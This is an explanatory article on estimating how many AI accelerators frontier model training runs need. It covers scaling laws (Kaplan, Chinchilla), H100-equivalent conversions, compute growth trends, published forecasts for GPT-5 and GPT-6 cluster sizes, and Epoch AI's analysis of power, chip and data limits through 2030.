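# How many accelerators the next frontier model needs: scaling forecasts and political limits

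## From scaling laws to a number of accelerators, 2020–2022

Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Meta train their AI models on accelerators, chips built for AI calculations. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable or the largest of its time, takes thousands of these chips running for weeks or months. Models improve predictably as developers train them with more computation, and developers had been multiplying that computation every year. Between 2020 and 2024, forecasters concluded from these two regularities that the next generations of models would each need millions of accelerators.

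Training runs of that size would use a noticeable share of the world's chip production and as much electricity as one or several large power stations deliver, so the number of accelerators also comes up in arguments about export controls, data-centre permits and limits on training.

### Counting chips

A language model is made up of parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. In training, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and a program then adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. These steps consist of multiplications and additions. Engineers count them in FLOP (floating-point operations), where one FLOP is a single calculation with decimal numbers, and measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Training compute is the total FLOP of the final training run. It excludes earlier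 experiments and inference, which is running the finished model for users, although both use the same kinds of chip.

The number of chips then follows from a division:

> chips = training compute / (speed per chip × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI's growth, puts typical values for large runs at 30–50%. Epoch also uses the identity in reverse, to infer training compute from hardware. ImageGPT, an early image model from OpenAI, reportedly took the equivalent of 2,500 days on one V100, an Nvidia chip of that time with a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s. Epoch multiplied these two figures by the 86,400 seconds in a day and an assumed utilisation of 30% to get 8.1×10^21 FLOP.

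The identity is true by definition, but its inputs can be wrong. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, treat the result as a lower bound because the division assumes that work spreads evenly over any number of chips without overhead. They tested it on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. With a 60-day run and 40% utilisation, they got 18,478 Nvidia H100 chips; Meta reports using more than 16,000. Xu and colleagues call this a sanity check, which seems right, because they assumed the run length, and doubling it would halve the answer.

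Comparing forecasts, clusters and legal thresholds requires one fixed set of inputs. The unit here is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing power of one H100. Xu and colleagues list that chip's peak as 0.989×10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision (each number takes up 16 binary digits), which rounds to 10^15. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds. At 40% utilisation, one H100e therefore supplies

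> 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64×10^6 s ≈ 3.5×10^21 FLOP

and dividing any training compute by 3.5×10^21 gives the number of H100e that could do the job in 100 days. At 30% utilisation the count rises by a third, at 50% it drops by a fifth, and a run twice as long halves it. So the conversion is good to within a factor of about two, which is tolerable when the disputes are over factors of ten.

### GPT-4 and its predecessor

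OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took about 3×10^23 FLOP to train. *GPT-4 Predictions*, an online essay from before GPT-4's release, calculated that a single V100 delivering about 60 trillion FLOP/s in practice would have needed some 165 years, so a 30-day run would have needed about 2,000 chips. The 30-day length was a guess. Epoch AI describes the same run as lasting two weeks, which would imply more than 4,000 chips. The standard conversion avoids this ambiguity by fixing the run length, and puts GPT-3 at fewer than 90 H100e.

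Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2×10^25 FLOP. The widely repeated hardware figures come from SemiAnalysis, a research newsletter on the chip industry, and OpenAI has not confirmed them. *GPT-4 Tokens*, a repost of the leaked details, gives 2.15×10^25 FLOP on about 25,000 A100s (the generation before the H100) for 90 to 100 days at 32–36% utilisation, and attributes the low utilisation partly to failures that forced restarts. The A100's peak is 312 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits. Multiplying 25,000 chips by that speed, by 34% and by 95 days gives 2.2×10^25 FLOP, so the leaked numbers are consistent with one another. This consistency is only limited support for them, since whoever compiled the list may have calculated one figure from the rest. Other rumours put the number at 10,000 A100s, which would have needed about six months at 40% utilisation, and that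 is also possible.

GPT-4 comes to about 5,700 H100e in standard units. This is lower than the original 25,000 A100s mostly because the H100 is a little over three times as fast. The rest of the difference comes from the somewhat higher utilisation and longer run assumed in the conversion. A count of physical chips is therefore of little use without knowing the type of chip.

In 2026 Nvidia reported that its GB300 system reached 1,648 trillion FLOP/s per chip while training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Earlier results on the GB200 were 606 trillion, and the standard H100e delivers 400 trillion after accounting for utilisation. At the reported rate, about 1,400 GB300 chips could supply GPT-4's training compute in 100 days.

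But that comparison overstates the new chip's advantage. A rate of 1,648 trillion would be 73% of the 16-bit peak that Xu and colleagues list for the B200, a close relative, and large runs rarely exceed 50%. The record almost certainly relies on arithmetic at 8 bits or fewer, which is faster, so its operations are not equivalent to 16-bit FLOP. Nvidia also set the record on only 256 chips. It reports that 1,024 chips kept 98.5% of the per-chip speed, but a frontier run uses tens of thousands. Part of the gain came from software, which alone raised the speed of the same GB300 system by half in six months.

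### The first scaling laws

Experiments at OpenAI gave developers a reason to make each training run larger than the last. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many small transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and were trained on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. The researchers measured each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next token on average, so a lower loss is better.

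The loss followed a power law, meaning that multiplying the input by a given factor lowered the loss by a fixed percentage. When training compute C was used optimally, the loss was proportional to C^−0.05 across eight orders of magnitude, so ten times the compute lowered it by about 11%. Doubling the number of parameters, with enough data and training, lowered it by 5%. The exact shape of the network had little effect on the loss.

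They also supplied the formula that connects a model's size to its training compute. In processing a token, the model uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass costs about 2N FLOP for a model of N parameters. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again. With D tokens the total is

> C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with more compute should use most of it for a bigger model rather than more text. The best model size N grew with compute C as C^0.73, and the best number of training tokens D only as C^0.27. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

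Kaplan and colleagues recognized that their laws could not hold indefinitely. If data grows as slowly as their recipe prescribes, the loss predicted by the compute law eventually falls below the minimum given by their separate law for data. The two curves cross at around 10^4 petaflop/s-days, or 9×10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. They expected the laws to break down at or before that point, and conjectured that models might by then have extracted all the reliable information in natural text. GPT-3's training compute was just below the crossing point. GPT-4's was more than twenty times above it, so forecasts of frontier training after 2020 would have been accurate only by chance unless they used a better law.

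### Chinchilla

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the better law two years later. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, based on over 400 models with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The paper attributes the disagreement with Kaplan partly to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters and which developers lower over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model regardless of the amount of data. Loss measured partway through a long schedule is worse than the loss of a run planned to end at that point, so their short runs looked less effective than they could have been. Their models were also mostly much smaller, and the curve of lowest achievable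 loss bends slightly with scale.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the prediction at full size. They trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. Gopher was four times larger and was trained on about a fifth as much text. Chinchilla outperformed it on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

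Their law has the form

> L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can foresee exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the penalty for a model of finite size, the third the penalty for finite data. The last two together make up the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. On the original fit E is 1.6934, A is 406.4, B is 410.7, α is 0.3392 and β is 0.2849.

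With C fixed, 6ND = C means that a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. The compute-optimal split is the point where shifting a little compute from one to the other no longer lowers the loss. By calculus, this is where α times the size penalty equals β times the data penalty. The best N then grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the first exponent in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. If N and D grow equally, the best model for ten times the compute is about 3.2 times larger and is trained on about 3.2 times as much text. At Chinchilla's scale, the best ratio is roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

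This ratio minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A smaller model needs less compute at inference, so a developer with many users may train one on more tokens per parameter than this ratio. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 38 tokens per parameter.

The change of recipe made a large difference to the number of chips needed. A model with ten times the parameters needs about 23 times the compute on Kaplan's exponents, but about a hundred times on Chinchilla's, since the data has to grow tenfold as well. Hoffmann and colleagues published a table of compute requirements, which lists 1.27×10^26 FLOP for an optimal model of one trillion parameters and 1.3×10^28 for one of ten trillion, trained on 216 trillion tokens. They did not give chip counts, but the second figure converts to 3.7 million H100e.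 The literature therefore already implied a run on millions of accelerators by March 2022. The table below includes xAI's Grok 4 for comparison, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run.

| Training run | Training compute (FLOP) | H100e for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3×10^23 | 90 |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2×10^25 | 5,700 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 11,000 |
| Optimal model, 1 trillion parameters | 1.27×10^26 | 36,000 |
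| Grok 4 (estimate) | 5×10^26 | 140,000 |
| Optimal model, 10 trillion parameters | 1.3×10^28 | 3,700,000 |

Hoffmann and colleagues warned of significant uncertainty in the bottom row because it extrapolates over many orders of magnitude. They had only two comparable runs at large scale (Chinchilla and Gopher), and they saw some curvature at high compute, which suggested that even their recipe might overstate the best model size.

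### What ten times the compute buys

When a developer uses the optimal split, the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The original constants give an exponent of −0.155, and 10^−0.155 is 0.70. Ten times the compute, and therefore ten times the H100e, removes about 30% of the reducible loss.

The total loss falls much less, because E is constant. At Gopher's compute, the original fit predicts a total loss of about 1.92 for an optimal model, of which 0.22 is reducible. Ten times the compute lowers the total to about 1.85, an improvement of 3–4%. The 30% fall in reducible loss and the 4% fall in total loss come from the same calculation, so it helps to check which figure an argument about diminishing returns uses.

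The constants turned out to be slightly wrong. For *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) had no access to DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart. Their fit to these points differed from the published one by far more than chance allows. One cause was that DeepMind's paper rounded β to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at typical dataset sizes. The other was a fitting program that stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed. The original constants had also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicted with DeepMind's other two methods and with the 20 it used for Chinchilla, whereas the new fit is consistent with 20.

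The re-fit kept the recipe but changed the constants to E = 1.8172, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these values, tenfold compute removes 34% of the reducible loss instead of 30%. Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute, compared with about 88 times under the original fit. Starting from GPT-4, that means 280,000 H100e instead of 500,000. The higher E partly offsets this gain because it leaves less loss to remove.

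Researchers are still revising the form of the scaling law. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws and reports smaller prediction errors than Chinchilla's form in most cases. The Chinchilla law is still accurate enough to estimate the number of chips to the nearest factor of two.

### Five times a year

A scaling law can help estimate how many chips a model of a given quality needs, but it contains no dates. To estimate how many chips developers will use in a given year, such as 2027, forecasters extrapolated the growth of training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months.

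The rate has some predictive record, though a short one. In 2024 Epoch AI projected the trend forward from GPT-3 to March 2023. Growth of 4 times a year gave 1×10^25 FLOP and growth of 5 times gave 3×10^25, on either side of its estimate for GPT-4. But these growth rates were measured on a sample that included later models. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch found rates between 3 and 7 times a year, depending on which models it counted. In mid-2020, those rates would have implied about 7×10^24 to 7×10^25 FLOP for March 2023, or 2,000 to 20,000 H100e. The GPT-4 estimate is in the middle of this FLOP range, which spans a factor of ten after less than three years.

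Epoch AI has also split the growth into the terms of the chip-count identity. For frontier models after 2018, it found that the number of chips per run grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of runs by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. The product of these factors is 3.6, which is well short of 5 for two separate reasons.

Missing data is one of them. Developers disclose different facts about different models, so Epoch measured each of the three trends on a somewhat different set. When it multiplied the three numbers for each model that had all three, the product grew by a factor of 4.27 a year, close to the 4.17 it measured directly for training compute. The remaining gap between about 4.2 and 5 arises because the split covers frontier AI models of every kind since 2018, while the headline rate covers language models since 2020. Epoch left utilisation out of the split. It had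 figures for only 22 models, which suggested an improvement of about 1.1 times a year.

Together, more chips and faster chips imply that the computing power behind a run grows by about 2.4 times a year. As a partial check, Epoch AI finds in a separate dataset that the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers has grown by 2.5 times a year since 2019. The rest of the growth in training compute comes from longer runs, the only factor with an obvious limit. Epoch AI expects runs to reach a practical maximum of about nine months around 2027.

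Measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), the accelerator count grows as fast as training compute, 5 times a year, because the conversion holds chip speed and run length fixed. The number of physical chips has grown only about 1.7 times a year, because developers also ran training for longer and bought faster chips. If runs stopped getting longer and chip speed kept improving at its old rate, compute growth of 5 times a year would require about 3.5 times as many physical chips each year. If the count kept growing 5 times a year from GPT-4's 5,700 H100e, a single run would pass one million H100e in mid-2026 and five million a year later. At 4 times a year, it would pass one million at the end of 2026.

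### From a law to a forecast

Neither the scaling law nor the trend shows that such a run will take place. The law predicts only the approximate loss if a developer uses a given amount of compute in a given way, and it would still be true if every developer had stopped at GPT-3. A forecast of chip numbers must also assume that the improvement is worth its price to someone and that the money to pay for it keeps growing.

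The first is hard to judge from the loss, which does not directly measure how useful a model is. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide large changes in what a model can do, and that its link to useful tasks needed study. Chinchilla and Gopher show how loose that link is. On the original fit, their losses are about 1.92 and 1.97, some 2% apart, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU. Reducing the loss by a few per cent can evidently be worth a good deal. But the law does not predict how much skill a given reduction will add, let alone how much revenue that skill will bring, and the next few per cent could be worth less.

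Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows by a factor of 3.5 each year. This is about what would be expected if compute grows fivefold a year while chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of roughly 1.5. At that rate, costs rise a hundredfold in less than four years.

In an early estimate of both chips and cost, SemiAnalysis calculated that training a conventional model of one trillion parameters would take 100,000 A100s about three months and cost some $300 million, which it considered feasible for the largest technology companies. For ten trillion parameters, the cost rose to about $30 billion. The increase is a hundredfold because, under the Chinchilla recipe, a model with ten times the parameters is trained on ten times the text. Even with a million A100s, ten times as many chips, training would take ten times as long, or about two and a half years. A developer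 would have to find many more chips or much faster ones, or settle for a smaller model, and the scaling law does not determine which.

Extrapolating the 5-times trend assumes that companies will keep making the same spending choices they made when a frontier run cost a small part of a large company's budget, even once it no longer does. In 2024, Epoch AI recommended 4 to 5 times a year as a baseline "before taking into account additional considerations", and it listed willingness to invest among the possible brakes, along with data, power and chip production. When Epoch later forecast how many models would exceed given amounts of training compute, it used several scenarios for AI investment, so that readers could see how much the forecast depended on spending.

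## Forecasts of millions of accelerators, 2023–2024

By early 2024, people who followed AI were estimating how many chips OpenAI would need for the unreleased GPT-5 and GPT-6. Most of them projected by model generation rather than by year. OpenAI had never said how much bigger each new GPT has to be than the last, so each forecaster chose a multiplier. By the usual estimates, GPT-4 took about 67 times as much training compute as GPT-3 but only six to twelve times as many chips, because the chips were faster and the run was longer. That step can be roughly summarized as either "ten times the chips" or "a hundred times the compute", and forecasts that extend these summaries over two generations can differ by a factor of ten.

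### Ten times the GPUs

*Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, an essay Maxime Riché posted on the discussion forum LessWrong in April 2024, estimates that GPT-5 would need 250,000 GPUs and GPT-6 would need 2.5 million. Riché started from the 15,000 to 25,000 GPUs that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4 and multiplied the upper figure by ten for each generation. At roughly 1 kW per GPU, including cooling and other overhead, GPT-5 would need 250 MW and GPT-6 would need 2.5 GW. The largest data centre he knew of drew about 150 MW, and a nuclear power plant delivers about 1 GW.

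Riché estimated the chip count as a step toward forecasting whether growth would slow. He multiplied the yearly growth rates for software efficiency (1.7), hardware efficiency (1.3) and investment. He guessed that investment had grown tenfold a year since the release of ChatGPT, which gives total growth of 22 times a year. He then supposed that a 2.5 GW site would take four years to build. A tenfold increase in GPUs over four years is only 1.8 times a year, which lowers total growth to 4 times a year. Much of this drop comes from the guess about investment. Before ChatGPT, investment had grown 2.8 times a year and the total 6.2 times, so the predicted slowdown from that older baseline is a factor of about 1.5.

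Riché gave the slowdown a probability of 33%, then lowered it to 15% after reading the comments. His argument depended on the whole run taking place at one site. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that Google had already trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, with chips at different sites working in step on the same model. Riché then found a Google demonstration of a single training job on more than 50,000 TPUs. A developer that can split a run this way could take 250 MW from each of ten sites, which is far easier than finding 2.5 GW at one. Riché conceded that his title overstated the claim.

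None of this changed the estimate of 2.5 million GPUs. If anything, a developer that can spread its chips over several sites is more likely to buy that many. Nesov thought the real limit was commercial. He argued that growth beyond $10–50 billion depends on whether the models keep becoming more useful, for instance by doing routine programming on their own.

### A share of the world's computers

Two months before Riché, the blogger Scott Alexander had assumed that each new GPT model would need 30 times the compute of the last. His Astral Codex Ten post, *Sam Altman Wants $7 Trillion*, responded to reports that OpenAI's chief executive was seeking that sum to expand chip production. Alexander based the multiple on training costs: $40,000 for GPT-2, $4 million for GPT-3, $100 million for GPT-4 and, by an estimate he called extremely unreliable, $2.5 billion for GPT-5. Each figure is 25 to 100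 times the one before. He settled on 30 and applied it to money, compute and electricity. On that assumption, GPT-6 would cost $75 billion and draw about 10 GW for six months.

He gave the number of chips as a share of all the computers in the world, in four steps:

1. All the world's computers together perform about 10^21 FLOP/s. GPT-4 took about 10^25 FLOP, so they could have trained it in 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours.
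2. OpenAI took six months, so it was using roughly 1/2000 of the world's computers.
3. Multiplying by 30 gives 1/70 for GPT-5, and multiplying again gives about half for GPT-6.
4. The world's stock of computers grows about tenfold every five years. With five years between generations, Alexander lowered GPT-6's share to a tenth.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, tried to reproduce this and got 0.1% instead of 10%. Alexander reported the correction two weeks later in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 317*. He had not checked Todd's calculation or worked out where the two differed, but he thought the lower figure was more reasonable.

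Most of the gap is in the fourth step. If the stock grows tenfold between generations while the compute grows thirtyfold, the share only triples each time. Starting from 1/2000, it reaches about 1/700 for GPT-5 and 1/220 (0.45%) for GPT-6. Alexander seems to have included the growth for only part of the ten years.

The rest could come from the first step, because the world's computing capacity is poorly known. Alexander's 10^21 FLOP/s is within the range that AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* gives for the end of 2015, on a page the group has since marked as out of date. AI Impacts' newer *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) estimates about 4×10^21 FLOP/s for GPUs and TPUs alone, with a range of 1.4 to 7.8×10^21. Dividing 0.45% by four to account for this gives 0.11%, almost exactly Todd's result. Todd may well have calculated his figure differently,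 but this calculation needs only Alexander's own assumptions and a more recent estimate of capacity.

The newer count is rough too. AI Impacts multiplied consultancies' GPU sales figures by typical performance per dollar and guessed how many years a GPU lasts. The total includes graphics cards in home computers, which no developer could gather for a training run. It also uses 32-bit speeds, but AI chips are much faster at the 16-bit arithmetic used in training.

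On this reconstruction, the correction doesn't affect the estimate of how many chips GPT-6 needs. Alexander's training compute is 30 × 30 × 10^25, or 9×10^27 FLOP, regardless of how many computers exist. In standard units that is 2.6 million H100e for 100 days. His world total of 10^21 FLOP/s equals the peak speed of one million H100s, so it was far too low by 2024. Expressing the requirement as a share of the world's computers makes it vivid, but dividing by such an uncertain total adds an error that the chip count doesn't have.

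Alexander also asked whether anyone would pay, and compared the process to an epidemic. If each generation impresses investors or lowers the cost of the next one enough, companies keep building. If not, the boom ends and larger models arrive decades later, as chip production catches up. He thought Microsoft or Google could afford $75 billion only by committing perhaps half of their resources, and would do so only if GPT-5 was a great success. He regarded training data as the hardest physical input to obtain. GPT-6 would need hundreds of trillions of tokens, more text than he thought existed, and money alone might not solve the shortage.

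### Clusters by calendar year

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, avoided the question of what counts as a generation by projecting the largest training cluster at two-year intervals. The projections appear in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, his widely read essay series of June 2024. The last column below applies the standard conversion to his clusters and is not part of his projections.

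| Year | H100e | Cost | Power | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 3.5×10^25 |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 3.5×10^26 |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | 3.5×10^27 |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | 3.5×10^28 |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | 3.5×10^29 |

In the first row, Aschenbrenner starts from the rumoured 25,000 A100s and counts an H100 as two to three A100s. The ratio of their peak speeds is slightly above three, which would give 7,800 H100e, so his starting figure is a little high. Each later row multiplies the cluster by ten, because he found that training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of 3.2) a year. He allowed 1 kW of power per H100e. SemiAnalysis had estimated 1.4 kW for a real H100 with its share of cooling and networking, but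 he expected some improvement in efficiency.

His figures are the cost of building the cluster. The often-quoted $100 million for GPT-4 covers only about three months' rent on the chips, and he pointed out that nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months. A developer also needs the cluster for experiments, failed runs and other models. He calculated $500 million in two ways: 25,000 A100s at $1 an hour each for two to three years, or 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each, doubled because chips make up about half the cost of a cluster.

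The growth rate is the weakest part of the table. Aschenbrenner applied the growth rate of training compute to cluster size, but some of the growth in training compute had come from longer runs, which need no extra chips. At the 2.5 times a year that Epoch AI measured for the leading AI supercomputers, 10,000 H100e in 2022 would grow to about 15 million in 2030 rather than 100 million, because a small difference in annual growth compounds over eight years.

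He supported the extrapolation with revenue figures. OpenAI's annual revenue rate had reportedly grown from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion six months later. If it kept doubling every six months, it would reach about $10 billion in early 2025. At the same growth rate, a large technology company could reach $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026, enough to justify clusters of the size projected for 2028. Two data points are weak evidence for such a projection. His claim that each tenfold increase in investment had so far paid for itself was better supported, but it covered only the early, cheap increases.

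In Aschenbrenner's projection, the largest cluster also takes a growing share of the world's chips. He estimated that manufacturers would ship 5–10 million H100e in 2024 and about 100 million in 2028. The largest cluster would grow from 1–2% of a year's shipments to 10%. He thought this plausible if the industry consolidated around a few leading developers.

By the end of that year, chip companies were also talking about clusters of this size. Broadcom helps firms such as Google and Meta design their own accelerators, which it calls XPUs. In December 2024 its chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that three very large customers were each planning clusters of one million XPUs for 2027, "across a single fabric" (*AVGO Q4 2024 Earnings Call*). A fabric is the network that connects the chips, so the phrase suggests one machine rather than chips spread over unconnected sites. SiliconANGLE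 (2024) reported the remark more loosely, as over a million chips in networked clusters by the end of 2027. Tan repeated the expectation three months later (*AVGO Q1 2025 Earnings Call*). Elon Musk had meanwhile announced that his company xAI would expand its Colossus supercomputer from 100,000 GPUs to a million, according to Tom's Hardware (*AI GPU clusters with one million GPUs are planned for 2027*).

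Unlike the extrapolations, these statements are evidence of what customers were planning. But Broadcom was selling both the chips and the networking, and Tan used the plans to support a market forecast of $60–90 billion for 2027. The computing power of a million XPUs also depends on the chip. A million of Google's TPU v5p chips are equivalent to about 460,000 H100s, while a million Nvidia B200s (the generation after the H100) are equivalent to 2.25 million. Tan did not say that any customer would use a whole cluster for one training run.

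### GPT-6 in one unit

To compare these forecasts, it helps to start all of them from GPT-4's 2×10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's earlier steps were closer to 100 times than to 30, and many forecasters round them up to 100. Two such steps put GPT-6 at 2×10^29 FLOP:

> 2×10^29 FLOP / 3.5×10^21 FLOP per H100e ≈ 58 million H100e for 100 days

A nine-month run would need about 21 million. For scale, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's total AI computing power at about 20 million H100e in May 2026.

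Riché's 2.5 million GPUs would supply about a tenth of the 2×10^29 FLOP that the hundredfold step requires, even if they were all B200s. At 2.25 H100e each, they amount to 5.6 million H100e, which supply about 2×10^28 FLOP in 100 days. Supplying the full amount in that time would take 26 million B200s.

| What a generation means | GPT-6 training compute (FLOP) | H100e for 100 days | The same in B200s |
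|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the GPUs, still A100s | 2.7×10^27 | 780,000 | 350,000 |
| 10 times the GPUs, B200s by GPT-6 | 2×10^28 | 5.6 million | 2.5 million |
| 30 times the compute | 1.8×10^28 | 5.2 million | 2.3 million |
| 100 times the compute | 2×10^29 | 58 million | 26 million |

Riché and Alexander forecast nearly the same compute, because ten times as many GPUs per generation, combined with the improvement from the A100 to the B200, gives about 30 times the compute. This agreement is weak confirmation, since both started from the same estimates for GPT-4. Their electricity forecasts differ, at 2.5 GW for Riché and 10 GW for Alexander. Alexander scaled up GPT-4's consumption as if chips would never become more efficient. Riché kept 1 kW per GPU, which is too low for the B200-generation chips that would make his compute forecast match Alexander's. An Nvidia rack with 72 chips of that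 generation draws 120–130 kW, so 2.5 million chips would need 4 to 4.5 GW before cooling.

In 2025 Nesov calculated what the hundredfold step would require using Rubin Ultra, a system that Nvidia had announced for 2027. He estimated 1.6×10^18 FLOP/s at 16 bits for each rack and assumed a four-month run at 40% utilisation. To reach 2×10^29 FLOP, a developer would need about 30,000 racks, costing about $360 billion in total. These racks are equivalent to 48 million H100e, which matches the estimate of 58 million after adjusting for a run of 120 days instead of 100. Both calculations use the chip-count identity, so their agreement confirms only the arithmetic. The price comparison is more informative, with Nesov's total nearly five times Alexander's $75 billion.

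The number of GPUs in these racks depends on what counts as a GPU. Each Rubin Ultra rack holds 576 dies (separate pieces of silicon), packaged four to a chip, so the 30,000 racks contain 4.3 million chips. Nvidia had decided to call every die a GPU from the Rubin generation onwards, which makes the total 17 million GPUs. So "a few million chips" could be correct for GPT-6 even on the hundredfold definition, if the chips are fast enough.

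Nesov was replying to a claim that tens of billions of dollars would buy a GPT-6-sized model in 2028. They again disagreed about the definition of a generation. The other side defined it as a 500-fold increase in *effective* compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, so two generations are a 250,000-fold increase. If training compute grows 4 times a year from 2023 and algorithmic efficiency 3 times, a model reaches that increase in 2028 with only 2×10^28 FLOP, or 5.8 million H100e.

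This definition makes sense because buyers care about what a model can do, not how many operations went into it. But it makes the chip count depend on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is hard to measure. Nesov objected that many algorithmic improvements help only at a certain scale or with a certain kind of data, and that the long-run gain is perhaps 1.5 times a year. At that rate, the same 250,000-fold increase takes about seven years and 3×10^29 FLOP, which raises the number of chips required from 5.8 million H100e to 87 million.

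### Which inputs move the answer

Utilisation matters least of the terms in the chip-count identity, changing the number of chips needed by a factor of 1.7 across its usual range. Numerical precision changes it by a factor of about two, because chips such as the H100 and B200 run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. At 8 bits, 2.5 million B200s could perform about 4×10^28 operations in 100 days, though not all of those operations would count towards a target set in 16-bit FLOP.

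The length of the training run matters more. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, by Epoch AI, considers runs of two to nine months. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP would need 96 million H100e if it lasted two months and 21 million if it lasted nine. Developers have already gained part of this reduction by lengthening their runs, and forecasters can count the rest only once.

Chip speed affects only the number of physical chips needed, but the effect is large. A B200 does the work of about seven A100s at 16-bit precision, and Nesov estimates that a four-die Rubin Ultra chip does the work of nearly forty.

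The estimated amount of compute depends most on how forecasters define a generation, because they apply that multiplier twice to get from GPT-4 to GPT-6. Any disagreement about the multiplier is therefore squared. Defining a generation as 100 times the compute instead of 30 raises the estimate for GPT-6 by a factor of 11, and using 100 instead of 10 raises it by a factor of 100.

GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, as Epoch AI explains in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, so none of these steps describes the generation that OpenAI released. Aschenbrenner's projection is easier to check because it gives a year and a cluster size and does not depend on what OpenAI calls its models.

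## Whether such runs could be powered, supplied and connected, 2024–2025

A cluster equivalent to ten million H100s needs the output of several power stations, a large part of a year's chip production and a network fast enough to keep the chips busy. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether developers could obtain all of this by 2030. It started from training compute growing fourfold a year, which leads to runs of about 2×10^29 FLOP in 2030. Such a run would match GPT-6 under the hundredfold definition and need 58 million H100e for 100 days. Epoch concluded that it would likely be feasible, but left open whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars the cluster would cost.

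### Four limits on a run in 2030

Epoch estimated four limits separately: electricity, chip manufacture, training data and latency (the unavoidable delays when a calculation's steps must happen in sequence). For electricity and chips, it projected the supply in 2030, subtracted what rival developers and other uses would take, and calculated the largest training run the rest could support. Most inputs were ranges based partly on judgement, and a simulation drew from them at random, so the results are also wide ranges.

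| Limit | Projection for 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 1×10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chip manufacture | 20–400 million H100e | 1×10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Latency | at least 0.3–0.4 milliseconds per layer and batch | 3×10^30 to 1×10^32 |

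Epoch estimated that a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP in 2030 would need about 6 GW, roughly 200 times as much power as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. That training ran on 16,000 H100s, which drew about 1,700 W each with cooling and supporting hardware, or 27 MW in total. The 2030 run would need 5,000 times as much computation, but Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24.

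In 2030, 6 GW would power about 14 million H100e. That would be enough for the training run only because it would last 216 days and use 8-bit precision, which allows twice as many operations per second as 16-bit. At Llama's 72 days and 16 bits, the same run would need about 34 GW. The 6 GW estimate therefore already includes the gains from longer runs and lower precision.

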